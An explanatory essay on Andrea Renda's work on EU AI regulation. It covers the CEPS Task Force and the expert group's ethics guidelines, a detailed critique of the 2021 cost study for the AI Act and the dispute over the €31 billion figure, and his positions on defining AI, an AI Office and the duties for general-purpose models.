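# Andrea Renda on EU AI policy, the AI Act and digital regulation

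## From AI ethics to a proposal for law, 2018 to 2020

Andrea Renda, a specialist in law and economics, is director of research at the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a think tank in Brussels. He has worked on EU rules for artificial intelligence since 2018. He sat on the expert group that wrote the EU's ethics guidelines for AI, led the study of what a law on AI would cost, and has since commented publicly on that law, the AI Act.

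Renda studied economics at Luiss in Rome and law and economics in Hamburg, and took a doctorate in law and economics in Rotterdam, according to his CEPS staff page, *Andrea Renda*. His older speciality is regulatory impact analysis, which means estimating what a rule will cost and achieve before anyone adopts it. He has taught a course on it at the College of Europe in Bruges since 2007, and took up the "Google Chair" for Digital Innovation there in September 2017, according to the Groupe d'études géopolitiques's biography of him. He is also adjunct professor of digital policy at the European University Institute in Florence. He became director of research at CEPS on 1 November 2023.

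CEPS calls itself an independent policy research institute. It receives money from the EU and from companies, which pay for membership and for seats in its task forces. For the 2018 Task Force on AI, it charged corporate members €1,500, non-members €5,000, and NGOs, trade unions and academics €300, according to CEPS's *Artificial Intelligence*, the notice for the second meeting. The Commission's digital department commissioned the cost study under a standing contract, according to CEPS's *Study to support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*. Renda has advised the Commission on AI, led a team that it paid, and publicly judged the resulting law, often discussing his own team's figures when he talks about the Act's costs.

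### How the EU makes a law, and what the AI Act requires

The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts nearly all EU laws. With a major proposal it publishes an impact assessment, which is its own analysis of the problem, the options (including doing nothing) and the likely costs and benefits of each. Outside contractors often supply a separate support study. The European Parliament and the Council, where ministers of the member states sit, then amend the proposal. It becomes law only when both adopt the same text.

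The Commission proposed the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. The Act takes a risk-based approach, in which duties increase with the risk posed by an AI system's use. The proposal had four categories of risk, as Smuha and Morandini explain in a guide to it. The highest is a short list of banned practices, such as social scoring. Next are high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Their providers must manage risks, keep documentation, allow for human oversight and complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the legal requirements before it is sold or used. Chatbots and synthetic media carry transparency duties, so that people know what they are dealing with. Everything else is minimal risk and carries almost no new duties. During the negotiations, legislators added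 separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and be built into many products. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment adopted in June 2026, delayed and simplified some of these duties.

### The CEPS Task Force

In 2018 the debate about AI was about ethics, and it was far from clear that the EU would legislate at all. Renda chaired a CEPS Task Force on AI ethics that met four times that year. *Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, 2019) draws 44 recommendations from its discussions. He wrote in a personal capacity but presented many of the recommendations in the Task Force's name, so it is hard to separate his own view from the group's.

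His complaint was that the world had too many principles already. Six of the documents in circulation held 47 between them, with a good deal of overlap, and none told a developer which ones were compulsory. He proposed that the EU sort its principles into three levels:

- *Lawful AI*: principles that follow from EU law and bind everyone. Do no harm; protect people's integrity, security and privacy; respect their dignity, which includes not discriminating against them; protect individual freedom and the democratic process.
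- *Responsible AI*: good practice, desirable in general and necessary in some fields. This covers the role of humans, checks at every stage from the data to the output, and transparency.
- *Sustainable AI*: alignment with the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. A firm could ignore these and still sell in the EU, but public bodies might insist on them in what they buy.

Renda drew the compulsory level narrowly, tying it to intent and design. A system built to discriminate would be unlawful in itself, while the maker of a system that discriminated by accident would face liability afterwards. He argued that a wider rule would stifle innovation. But most of the bias he describes elsewhere in the same text is accidental. In one of his cases, Xerox reportedly noticed in 2012 that a recruiting algorithm favoured applicants who lived nearby, because they stayed longer, and that this unintentionally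 shut out minorities who could not afford the local housing. Under his scheme such a tool could go on the market, and rejected applicants would have a remedy only later, if they ever found out. The AI Act instead requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias beforehand, whatever their intent.

He was also wary of the popular demand for a "human in the loop". If a doctor or official is liable for overriding the machine but not for following it, they will follow it even when it is plainly wrong. Renda preferred to require a responsible human, someone who answers for the outcome and from whom an injured person can get redress. He made exceptions for medical diagnosis, courts and the police, where he wanted a person in the process itself.

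The Task Force report had a list of forbidden uses and a longer list of borderline ones, and it is interesting to hold these against the later law. The forbidden examples were lethal autonomous weapons for which no human is accountable, and life-or-death decisions that people hand over entirely to an algorithm, such as a kidney exchange with no human intervention. The AI Act does not cover military systems, so the weapons fell out of its scope. The borderline list fared better. It included predictive policing, facial recognition, social credit scores and conversational bots. The Act now has a ban on social scoring, partial bans on police forecasts about individuals and on live facial recognition in public places, and a disclosure duty for chatbots. (Renda filed social scoring under "borderline", though his own text said that the EU should rule it out.)

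He was cautious about enforcement. He set out seven options, from binding rules to moral suasion, and chose what he called monitored self-regulation. The Commission would publish its guidelines, monitor the market, and intervene only if services fell short. He and the Task Force did not see enough reason for public certification or mandatory standards, because companies were already producing their own certification schemes and early standards can lock a young technology into a poor design. Small firms might also end up buying ready-made algorithms from large suppliers, which could comply at lower cost. He found the idea of AI rules as "the new GDPR", after the EU's data protection law, interesting but not compelling, since it was too early to know the GDPR's effects.

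Of the 39 listed members besides Renda, more than thirty came from companies, trade associations and consultancies, among them Google, Facebook, Microsoft, IBM and Intel. The list included no consumer organisation or trade union, and academics appeared mostly as guest speakers. One would expect such a group to prefer self-regulation, but the recommendations also called for a form of strict liability, under which an injured consumer need not prove fault. They also proposed regulatory sandboxes, supervised settings in which firms would have to show that ethically doubtful products protect users before selling them. Although much of the later argument was about his cost figures, Renda also advised the Commission not to rely on cost-benefit analysis alone when weighing rules for AI, and to treat the protection of fundamental rights as a separate criterion.

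### The High-Level Expert Group

The Task Force wrote largely for the benefit of the High-Level Expert Group on AI, to which Renda also belonged. The Commission set up this independent group of 52 members in June 2018. Smuha (2019), who coordinated the group at the Commission, explains in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* that its job was to produce ethics guidelines for people who build and use AI, and policy and investment recommendations for governments.

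The group published a draft of the guidelines in December 2018, and Renda criticised it two months later in the Task Force report. The draft had ten requirements, which overlapped a lot and were not ranked. Some were sweeping, such as a right to opt out of even indirect AI decisions, which could require a border guard, a tax office or a doctor to stop using a piece of software for one particular person. Another requirement, that AI be accessible to everyone, made little sense for a tool that only radiologists use. He thought such provisions would lead to massive over-regulation if enforced and remain wishful thinking if not. The draft also didn't say what would happen to a system that could not explain its results, and Renda asked whether it would be unethical but still lawful.

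More than 500 people and organisations commented on the draft, and the final *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* came out on 8 April 2019. Trustworthy AI, in the group's definition, is lawful, ethical and robust. The guidelines start from four principles (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability) and derive seven requirements from them:

1. human agency and oversight
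2. technical robustness and safety
3. privacy and data governance
4. transparency
5. diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
6. societal and environmental wellbeing
7. accountability

Each comes with a list of questions for developers. The group piloted these questions from summer 2019 and planned to revise them in early 2020, as the European Audiovisual Observatory reported at the time. The final version, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), followed in July 2020. It is a self-assessment, and nobody outside the firm checks the answers. In its policy and investment recommendations of June 2019, the group had already moved some way from self-regulation. It asked for a single European market for trustworthy AI and a risk-based approach to regulation, and advised the Commission to consider mandatory assessments for private systems that significantly affect people's lives.

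It is unclear how much Renda influenced the guidelines. CEPS and the European University Institute both list him as a member of the group, but the group issued its texts collectively, and the documentation shows little beyond his membership. Some changes made after the December draft parallel his work, but this is weak evidence of influence because there were 51 other members and 500 commenters. "Lawful" became a separate component of trustworthy AI, as "lawful AI" was the first level of his scheme, and the number of requirements fell from ten to seven. The guidelines treat all seven as equally important, contrary to what he had pressed for hardest.

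The sharpest criticism came from another member, the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who called the process "ethics washing" in an article published as the guidelines came out. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary* is an extract from it. Metzinger was not proud of the compromise, though he thought it the best text on the subject in the world. He considered the guiding idea of trustworthy AI conceptual nonsense, because only people can be trustworthy. He also objected that the group had too many industry representatives and too few ethicists. He had helped to draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, and he complained that the group had reduced them to "critical concerns".

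Smuha defends the group's membership in her account. The Commission had asked for something that developers could act on, and working out which practical steps make a system transparent takes engineers, computer scientists and lawyers as well as philosophers, along with the firms that deploy AI and the organisations that represent workers and consumers. She has a point, though as the group's coordinator she was defending her own process. Her argument does not answer the complaint about the red lines, however, because needing engineers' knowledge to write a checklist is a poor reason to let companies soften a list of prohibitions that might bind them. Metzinger and Renda, who had wanted an explicit list of prohibited uses, agreed more on this question than their tone suggests.

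### Why principles needed a law

People close to the process knew the weakness of voluntary guidelines. Smuha wrote that following them could become an empty PR exercise. Stix (2021), in *Actionable Principles for Artificial Intelligence Policy*, used the group's guidelines as a case study and started by observing that ethics principles often fail to make it into government policy.

Plans for AI legislation advanced faster than the monitoring that Renda had asked for. Ursula von der Leyen promised AI legislation in her 2019 bid to lead the Commission, and in February 2020 the Commission published a White Paper that proposed mandatory requirements for high-risk uses. In his writing from that year, Renda treated a legal framework as the natural next step.

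His main text on the subject is "Europe: Toward a Policy Framework for Trustworthy AI", a chapter in the *Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI* (2020). Renda argues that ethics was so prominent in the European strategy because the EU wanted both to protect citizens and civil society from abuses of digital technology and to raise the standard that companies must meet to enter its wealthy Single Market. The second aim makes ethics part of a plan for competitiveness. He considers the expert group one of the most peculiar steps in the strategy. It was an independent body of 52 people with many different interests, accompanied by an open forum called the AI Alliance. The group's advice allowed the Commission to put forward guidelines that were now "paving the way for a comprehensive, risk-based policy framework".

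Guidelines could not be the last step, largely because the aim was to set a condition for market access. A company can ignore a guideline and go on selling, so keeping it out of the market takes law. In response to the group's draft, Renda had also asked what happens when a system fails the requirements, which only a legal rule can settle.

In a companion chapter, *Moral Machines* (2020), Renda also worries about a digital arms race between the United States and China in which AI becomes an end rather than a means, and military and domestic security uses come before civilian ones that might do more for society and the environment. In 2019, he had similarly regretted that the Commission's plans for AI had no link to the Sustainable Development Goals.

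The clearest outline of the kind of law Renda favoured comes from a talk he gave to an Oxford University commission on AI and government. Neudert (2021) summarised the ideas from the meeting in *Good governance for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, so the wording is hers and some of the content may be the commission's. In her summary, regulation should rest on principles, such as the expert group's four, and aim at outcomes, with technology as a means to social goals. It should be based on risk, because uses of AI differ too much for a single set of rules to fit them all. It should also be agile, with expert groups drawn from many sides regularly revising their view of which products deserve trust, since a fixed text would soon be out of date.

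The AI Act adopted the risk-based part in full. It also adopted much of the principles-based part, through the EU's "new approach" to product rules, which Renda had singled out in 2019 as the plainest example of flexible regulation. Under that approach, legislators write the essential requirements into the law, and technical standards and conformity assessment supply the detail. The social and environmental goals mostly ended up in voluntary codes of conduct.

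In the *Cambridge Handbook of Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, the international lawyer Burri finds that ethical frameworks for AI shaped the Commission's proposal, while international law played only a marginal role.

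## The 2021 cost study and the dispute over its figures

The Commission's White Paper of February 2020 listed five requirements for high-risk AI: suitable training data, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and robustness and accuracy. The Commission hired CEPS and two consultancies, ICF and Wavestone, to estimate what these would cost if they became law. The study's title page lists thirteen authors for the whole text, so the figures are not Renda's alone. The team finished in April 2021, the same month the Commission proposed the AI Act.

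Most of the study covers subjects other than compliance costs. The first part surveys the harm that AI can do to fundamental rights and safety, of which discrimination is the best documented. The authors argue that risk depends on how people use and govern a system, which is also the reasoning behind a risk-based law. The second part compares foreign frameworks, such as Canada's directive on automated decisions and Singapore's voluntary model. No country had yet tried a single law for all of AI. The third part covers the public consultation on the White Paper, which drew 408 position papers and 6,667 free-text answers. In at least 74 of the papers, respondents said the definition of "high-risk" was unclear or needed improvement. Costs worried people much less, and 344 papers raised no explicit concern about them. The fourth part covers compliance costs, and people still dispute it.

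### Pricing an average AI system

The team used the Standard Cost Model, a Dutch method, adopted by nearly all EU governments, for measuring the cost of paperwork. The German version includes tables of the standard number of minutes for each activity at each level of difficulty. An analyst breaks a legal requirement into activities, looks up the minutes, multiplies them by a wage, and adds the cost of anything the firm has to buy and anyone it has to hire. The team used a wage of €32 an hour, the EU average for the information and communication sector.

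For the requirement on training data, the study listed nine tasks, including checking the quality of the dataset beforehand (545 minutes) and testing the system (1,685 minutes). Together the nine take a little over 86 hours, which comes to €2,763 at €32 an hour. The team noted that a firm might also have to buy more data, but did not include that cost here. For human oversight, by contrast, the labour costs only €864, and nearly all the rest of the cost is for a tenth of a data scientist's time for a year.

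| Requirement | Minutes | Labour at €32 an hour | Staff and purchases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 5,181 | €2,763 | none | €2,763 |
| Documents and records | 2,231 | €1,190 | €3,200 | €4,390 |
| Information | 6,800 | €3,627 | none | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | 1,620 | €864 | €6,900 | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | 4,750 | €2,533 | €8,200 | €10,733 |
| All five | 20,582 | €10,977 | €18,300 | €29,277 |

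The team compared the €29,277 with the cost of developing an average custom system, which it put at €170,000 using price guides from a few commercial websites. This gives the study's best-known number, a compliance cost of about 17% of the development cost.

Most of the experts at one of the team's workshops thought €32 an hour was too low for AI staff. The team kept the figure, replying that those who objected worked in richer economies. At €50 an hour, the same hours and staff would cost about €42,700, or 25% of €170,000. But higher wages would also make the system more expensive to develop, so the percentage would probably rise by less.

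I find the €170,000 more troubling.

The team treated each €170,000 of development cost as one "AI unit", so a large system counts as several units and a cheap one as a fraction. It considered the exact value unimportant because later calculations use only the percentage. That holds if compliance costs are proportional to the system's price, but reading a regulation takes as long for a cheap tool as for an expensive one. At 17%, bringing a €5,000 recruitment tool into compliance would cost about €860, or 27 hours' work. That is hard to believe when the provider has to keep records, run security tests and arrange human oversight.

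### From one system to the whole market

To get from one system to the economy, the team divided total spending on AI by €170,000 and multiplied the result by €29,277, which amounts to taking 17.2% of all spending. It used two commercial forecasts of the world market, a lower one from 2018 and a higher one from 2020, and gave the EU a 22% share. Then it made two reductions. For 2025 the steps look like this, in billions of euros:

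| Step | EU, low | EU, high | World, low | World, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI | 31.7 | 66.3 | 144.0 | 301.2 |
| Cost if every system must comply | 5.5 | 11.4 | 24.8 | 51.9 |
| After a 36% reduction for existing practice and learning | 3.5 | 7.3 | 15.8 | 33.0 |
| If only 10% of systems are high-risk | 0.35 | 0.73 | 1.6 | 3.3 |

The study's summary gives a cost range of €1.6 to €3.3 billion, which is for the whole world. The EU's share is €347 million to €726 million.

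The 36% figure rests mostly on assumptions. The team wanted to subtract the business-as-usual factor, the share of the cost that firms would bear anyway. It ranked 17 sectors by how heavily they use data, reasoning that data-intensive firms already know similar rules from the GDPR, and assumed that the best-prepared sector, IT, would save half the cost. Transport, with about a ninth of IT's data intensity, would save 5.6%. Across the economy, this reduces the cost by only about 9%. The rest of the 36% comes from an assumed schedule by which the other sectors narrow the gap with IT between 2021 and 2025.

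The team gave no evidence for the 10% either, and wrote that the actual proportion was unknown. Another simplification lowers the projected total instead, because it counts the cost of each system only once, in the year of its sale, although €12,800 of the €29,277 is a yearly staff cost.

### The price of certification

Certification is an additional cost, which the team estimated for two routes. In an EU-type examination, a notified body (an independent organisation that member states authorise to check products) examines a single product. The firm spends 150 hours on the technical file, and the notified body spends about 50 hours on review, testing and audit at €300 to €400 an hour. The total is €23,000, or €16,800 if the product needs another conformity assessment anyway, since the two can share testing and paperwork.

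The other route uses a quality management system and is far more expensive for a firm that has none. Setting one up and taking a first product through it costs €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year, mostly to pay one person to maintain the system. Later products cost much less. These figures come largely from one person, Koen Cobbaert, a health software specialist at Philips, who described a firm of 100 employees with one medical device. Six of the 11 people who answered a survey at the team's workshop found his estimates the most realistic.

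Including certification doubles the upper cost estimate for the EU in 2025 to about €1.5 billion. For this total, the team assumed that every system would take the cheaper route, type examination. But its interviewees had said that notified bodies hardly ever carry out type examinations of software, because they lack the expertise and fear liability for defects they miss.

### The €31 billion

In July 2021 the Center for Data Innovation published a much larger figure. The Center is part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, which Tech Monitor describes as a pro-industry US think tank. Mueller's *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021) estimated that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. Mueller's press release, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, added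 that the Act would cost a small business with a turnover of €10 million up to €400,000, about 40% of its profits, for one high-risk product.

The €31 billion figure probably came from adding up the study's upper EU estimates for 2021 to 2025, before either reduction, which total €31.3 billion. That would be the cost of the Act only if every AI system in the EU were high-risk and no firm were already doing anything the law requires. The sum also starts in 2021, before the law could have applied to anyone. With the team's own reductions, the total for the same five years is €2.4 billion, or €4.4 billion with certification.

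This is the plain error in the dispute, and the Commission soon objected to it. Mueller told Tech Monitor in response that the sectors with high-risk uses make up as much as 35% of the European economy, and that the Commission's 10% figure was arbitrary. But even if 35% of all AI systems were high-risk, the cost would be about €11 billion, roughly a third of his total, before allowing for existing practice.

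In August, Haataja and Bryson examined the costs from a single organisation's point of view in *What costs should we expect from the EU’s AI Act?*. They insisted on distinguishing the support study from the Commission's impact assessment, because the Commission had relied on the study but left out some of its cost categories. The Center had missed this, among other things. Haataja and Bryson were independent of the study team but broadly supported the law, writing in *Reflections on the EU’s AI Act* (2022) that "overall we applaud this act".

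The study team replied on 24 September, in CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021). It made the same two objections to the €31 billion figure, that it left out the 10% and the business-as-usual factor. It also rejected the 35%, because the Act lists particular uses rather than whole sectors. In education, for instance, only systems that assess students or decide who gets a place are high-risk. These objections are right, but the team had contributed to the confusion, because the study's conclusion puts compliance at "roughly 17% of total AI investment cost" without saying there that this applies only to systems the law covers.

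CEPS's reply on the €400,000 figure was weaker. It said that its original numbers were different and that the Center had probably just added the €330,000 and the €71,400. But the study itself contains that sum, as a first-year maximum of €401,450 for a firm of 100 people. The Commission objected, more convincingly, that the Center had applied the figure to firms of up to 50 people. The study gives €216,000 to €319,000 for a firm of 50. On the Center's assumptions about profit, the upper figure would take about 32% of profit in the first year, and running costs would take about 7% a year after that. The Center therefore overstated the burden on a small firm without a quality system, but not by a large margin.

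### What is open to fair dispute

ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* quotes Mueller as saying, rightly, that the debate depends on the share of systems that count as high-risk. The Commission expected 5% to 15%, and CEPS conceded that researchers could challenge the 10% figure on various grounds. In December 2021 the Center made a better case than it had in July. Barczentewicz and Mueller (2021), in *More Than Meets The AI*, argued that the draft defined AI so broadly that a spreadsheet macro checking whether a child lives in a school's catchment area would be a high-risk system. If so, the number of regulated systems could be far higher than anyone had assumed. The objection was reasonable in 2021, though legislators later answered much of it by narrowing the definition.

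The other open question is how many firms already have a quality management system. According to ITIF, Commission staff said they had left its cost out of the impact assessment because most companies making AI already have one, and including it would be "misleading". Barczentewicz and Mueller replied that this counts only existing companies, while part of a new technology's promise lies in companies that do not exist yet. The study supports their objection. Its team warned that the upfront cost could keep small firms out of the market, and some interviewees said they might avoid regulated uses altogether. The Commission's assumption is plausible for medical device makers but much less so for a start-up that ranks job applicants.

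Mueller also challenged the business-as-usual factor, telling Tech Monitor that if firms already do what the law requires, that undermines the need for the law. The Commission replied that safety and fundamental rights cannot depend on companies' good will. The two points are compatible. Where firms already comply, the law costs little and changes little, so anyone who uses existing practice to lower the estimated cost should lower the expected benefit as well.

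The claim that investment would fall by nearly 20% is less well supported. The effect of a 17% compliance cost on investment depends on how strongly buyers and developers react to higher prices, which the study did not estimate. Any fall would also be limited to the systems that the law covers.

### What the study did not price

The team worked from the White Paper's five requirements, and the Act differs from them. It requires every provider of a high-risk system to have a quality management system, which the team had treated as one of two routes to certification and left out of the EU total. But it also lets most providers of stand-alone high-risk systems carry out the conformity assessment themselves, so many will never pay a notified body. The first difference raises the total and the second lowers it, so nobody can correct the figure without knowing how many firms each one affects.

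The team also excluded the cost of external legal advice. Its survey and research found fees of €250 to €1,600 an hour, but it could not say how many hours a firm would need. Many companies expected to need lawyers for every requirement, especially to reconcile the new duties with the GDPR. Everyone agreed that small firms would suffer most. The team did not estimate the cost of delayed market entry either. It focused on costs after the industry has adjusted, and called it "almost futile" to estimate the one-off costs of adjusting.

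General-purpose AI models are also missing, since legislators added the rules for them later. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated that the European Parliament's draft rules would cost 0.07% to 1.34% of the capital needed to build such a model. The estimate assumes San Francisco salaries, five full-time staff for three months and a failed first evaluation. It is not directly comparable to the 17% because the two percentages have very different bases. The draft was also not the final text.

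### Later use, and evidence on actual costs

The disputed figures continued to be used after the dispute. In March 2022, Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, asked the Parliament for a new assessment in *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act* (Voss, 2022). His complaints about the €32 wage, the missing legal fees and the firms that might give up on AI were sound. But he also repeated the Center's 35% and 40%, and wrote that a quality management system costs "at least €400,000", although the study had given that amount as the maximum.

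Mancini, Gerardi and Mumeni Urbani (2022), in *The AI Act*, reworked the study's estimate for small firms in three scenarios, one of which uses spending on research and development instead of the size of the AI market. The UK government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* criticised the study for calculating only total compliance costs. The government's analysts wanted to model wider effects too, such as the costs that firms pass on to consumers and the effect of regulation on trust.

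Industry was still using the 2021 figures five years later. Bonefeld-Dahl (2026), the head of the trade association DIGITALEUROPE, uses the Center's total in the headline of her article, *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, and repeats the 20% and 40% figures. She puts the initial cost for a firm of 50 at €320,000 to €600,000. The lower figure is the top of the range in the 2021 study. The upper one comes from a 2025 study by the German AI Association and appears to be the sum of €300,000 in annual operating costs, €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for personnel, so at least half of it is not an initial cost. Citing DIGITALEUROPE's own brief, she also puts the cost of complying with the Act at €3.3 billion a year, which is also the 2021 study's upper estimate for the whole world.

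Her most concrete evidence is the case of a manufacturer whose night-time production kept stopping because animals set off the safety barriers. The manufacturer developed an AI camera that could tell animals from people, but abandoned the project after looking at the Act's requirements, including documentation, security testing and monitoring after sale. If the account is accurate, the requirements kept a product off the market, a loss that the Standard Cost Model cannot measure. However, this is a single case from a lobby group, so it does not show how often this happens.

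Other recent evidence is more about what causes the costs than how large they are. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), a policy brief, lists redundant documentation and a lack of resources among the problems with the Act. When the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, it acknowledged that missing technical standards and late appointments of national authorities could raise compliance costs significantly. Legislators then delayed the high-risk duties, so firms have not yet had to meet the requirements whose costs the team estimated in 2021, and even the newest figures are forecasts.

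## Positions during the negotiation of the AI Act, 2021 to 2024

Renda's most detailed positions on what the AI Act should say are in three CEPS papers published between September 2022 and February 2023. He wrote all three with Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and one of them with two more colleagues, so the positions are shared. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, helped fund the two longer papers. Renda also advised EU policymakers during the negotiations, according to Euractiv, which interviewed him for a podcast.

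### How broadly to define AI

The definition of AI determines which software the Act can regulate. The Commission proposed a broad definition, with an annex listing the techniques it covered. The Council preferred a narrower one, limited to systems that "infer" how to do a task and have some autonomy, which comes close to including only machine learning. Renda and Engler (2023) argued for a broad definition in *What's in a Name?*.

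Their main reason was that simple software can do the same harm. If nobody explains a decision, a linear regression is as opaque as a neural network to the person affected. An error in someone's file can make even the most basic automated decision wrong, and examples of racial and gender bias in computer programs date from as early as the 1970s. Under a narrow definition, a firm could also evade the law by training a model, translating the result into step-by-step code and presenting it as an ordinary program, or by choosing a worse method. Many products mix learned and hand-written parts, and their providers would have to work out which parts the Act covered.

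The usual objection was that the definition would lead to over-regulation. Renda and Engler replied that a system could meet the definition without being subject to duties, because the annex of techniques and then the risk categories would filter systems out. The Commission expected less than 10% of systems to remain after the second filter. The first filter removed very little, since the annex included logic-based systems, statistical methods, and search and optimisation. The argument for the second relied on the Commission's estimate, for which the 2021 cost study had no evidence either. The reply also does not address Barczentewicz and Mueller's example of a spreadsheet macro for school catchment areas, which would still be regulated after both filters because access to education is on the high-risk list. Renda and Engler conceded, however, that a badly drawn list could catch trivial applications.

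The outcome was mixed for Renda and Engler. They had suggested the OECD's definition of AI, and the final text is close to it, but by then the OECD had added the word "infers". The Act's recitals also exclude systems that only follow rules written by people. A benefits office that scores claimants with a hand-written formula is therefore outside the Act, whatever harm the formula does. In *EU*, a note on the Commission's 2025 guidelines, the law firm Linklaters found plenty of grey areas left but doubted that they matter much, because the Act's main duties fall on narrow categories of use where the technology will often clearly be AI. This supports Renda and Engler on over-regulation but is less reassuring about the simple programs that worried them.

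### Letting an AI Office adjust the rules

Renda and Engler also thought that the high-risk duties were too uniform. Every high-risk system faced what they called a "full menu" of requirements, whatever its particular risks. Their alternative would work roughly like this:

1. The Act defines AI broadly and names the areas of concern, such as hiring.
2. An AI Office, working with technical experts and the regulators of each area, specifies which techniques and applications there count as high-risk.
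3. The same network fits the requirements to the use.
4. Conformity assessments then give the Office and the regulators information about how the systems work and what risks they carry, which helps them to refine the rules.

They used hiring as an example of how detailed this can get, citing the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's work on hiring software and disabled applicants. Software that scores speech may mark down someone with a speech impairment, a problem that a general accuracy requirement could easily miss.

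The proposal fits Renda's long-standing interest in better regulation, the EU's programme for improving how it makes laws. *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (2025), from CERRE, another Brussels think tank, treats neutrality between technologies as a core element of better regulation. To prepare for unforeseen technology, Renda similarly wanted legislators to write the law in broad terms and let officials update the details. Under the Commission's proposal, officials could have added a new technique to the annex by delegated act, which is much quicker than amending the law.

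Giving an office so much discretion is questionable for two reasons. A firm would not know whether it had duties until the Office had decided. The EU treaties also reserve the essential elements of a law for the legislators, and these arguably include who must obey it. Renda and Engler acknowledged only that keeping the member states in agreement would need care. The fourth step also has a practical weakness. Most providers of stand-alone high-risk systems assess themselves and hand over the documentation only if an authority asks for it, so the Office might learn little.

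The Commission set up an AI Office by its own decision in January 2024, before legislators adopted the Act, but under the Act the Office mainly oversees general-purpose models. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write most of the detail, although Renda and Engler had not wanted to leave the whole process to them. Legislators added some flexibility. The Commission can amend the list of high-risk uses by delegated act, and a system in a listed area can avoid the high-risk label if it only performs a narrow procedural task, as a spreadsheet macro probably would.

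In *The AI Act and Emerging EU Digital Acquis* (2022), Renda and his co-authors, including Bogucki and Engler, pointed out that the proposed AI Act gave no legal basis for using data protected as trade secrets in a regulatory sandbox, even to develop AI in the public interest. They wanted one added so that firms would not risk liability for taking part in an experiment.

### What a fixed list of risks leaves out

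Renda supported the risk-based approach throughout but objected to how the proposal defined risk. Bogucki and colleagues describe the proposal's model as "one AI system – one risk – one user", which leaves out harm that arises when several systems interact, even if each is low-risk on its own. The proposal also considered only safety and fundamental rights, not wider damage to society or the environment.

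Other gaps arose where the Act bordered on other laws. The Commission had left search engines, content moderation and most recommendation systems to its new rules for online platforms, but those rules did not require the same checks. It also assumed that medical device law covered AI in health, but that law leaves out medication trackers and the administrative systems that hospital doctors use. Systems already in use, such as the exam-monitoring software that spread during the pandemic, would be exempt until someone changed them significantly. The final Act kept a version of this exemption, though its bans also apply to old systems.

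Critics who feared over-regulation also disliked the list. *The case of the EU AI Act*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warned that rigid categories could stifle innovation and miss dangerous systems that don't fit them. Ebers (2024) criticizes the final Act for its closed risk categories, lack of risk-benefit analysis and limited use of empirical evidence. Gabriele Mazzini, who drafted the proposal at the Commission, went further in an interview for Brighteye Ventures' *The inside story of the EU's AI Act*. He now finds the EU's model too broad and too rigid, and would start sector by sector.

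Mazzini offers the strongest alternative to Renda's position. Both want rules that fit each sector, but Renda wanted one general law and an office to adapt it, and the office was never given that task. A purely sectoral approach, however, would need many separate laws, and it might take a long time to pass one for software that no existing regulator oversees, such as a tool for ranking job applicants.

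In 2022, Bogucki, Renda and two co-authors were firmer on enforcement than Renda had been in 2019, when he and his Task Force saw too little reason for public certification. They called certification by outside bodies a more powerful option than self-assessment, though potentially burdensome, and said that a single enforcement agency was "absolutely necessary". Because they wrote the paper jointly, it doesn't show exactly how far Renda's own view had changed. They also wanted people to be able to complain about AI systems and to sue collectively. The final Act provides for both, but it leaves most enforcement to national authorities.

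A separate CEPS Task Force, on AI and cybersecurity, also recommended certification. It advised standard-setters to aim for reliable AI rather than "trustworthy" AI, the expert group's term. These are not Renda's conclusions. *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity*, the Task Force's final report (Pupillo, Fantin and colleagues, 2021), lists him only as an invited speaker.

### Dividing the duties for general-purpose models

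The 2021 proposal assumed that one firm, the provider, develops a system and that its customer uses it. Engler and Renda (2022), in *Reconciling the AI Value Chain with the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*, set out seven common business arrangements, several of which did not fit. For example:

- A bank hires a contractor to build fraud-detection software. If the use is high-risk, the bank has the provider's duties, even if it doesn't fully understand the system, and the contractor has none.
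- US colleges buy software that helps them to set tuition prices. The vendor writes the code but never sees the data. The college has the data but little access to the code, so neither can check the whole system.
- A firm buys a high-risk system and trains it further. It takes over the provider's duties if it makes a "substantial modification", but the seller decides in advance, in its own conformity assessment, what counts as one.

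The draft AI Act classed a system as high-risk only if its intended purpose was on a list. General-purpose models have no single intended purpose, so their developers would nearly always have been exempt from the high-risk duties. In May 2022 the French presidency of the Council proposed instead to give these developers many of those duties directly.

Engler and Renda divided the duties using an idea that the legal scholar Guido Calabresi put forward in 1970. Responsibility should go to the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can most effectively identify and reduce a risk. They asked separately at what stage the risks are easiest to detect and who can best act on them. The answers can differ for a general-purpose model, because the developer doesn't know what a customer will do with it and the customer can't see inside it.

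Engler and Renda concluded that the firm building the high-risk system should keep the main duties and that the model's developer should help it meet them. Developers would state which uses they had designed the model for and which they considered unsafe, and would cooperate with customers before and after the product went on sale. They could also sign a voluntary code of conduct. Engler and Renda opposed a separate conformity assessment for every foreseeable use because no developer could predict them all. They called most of their proposals "soft commitments", although some of their options would be legal requirements.

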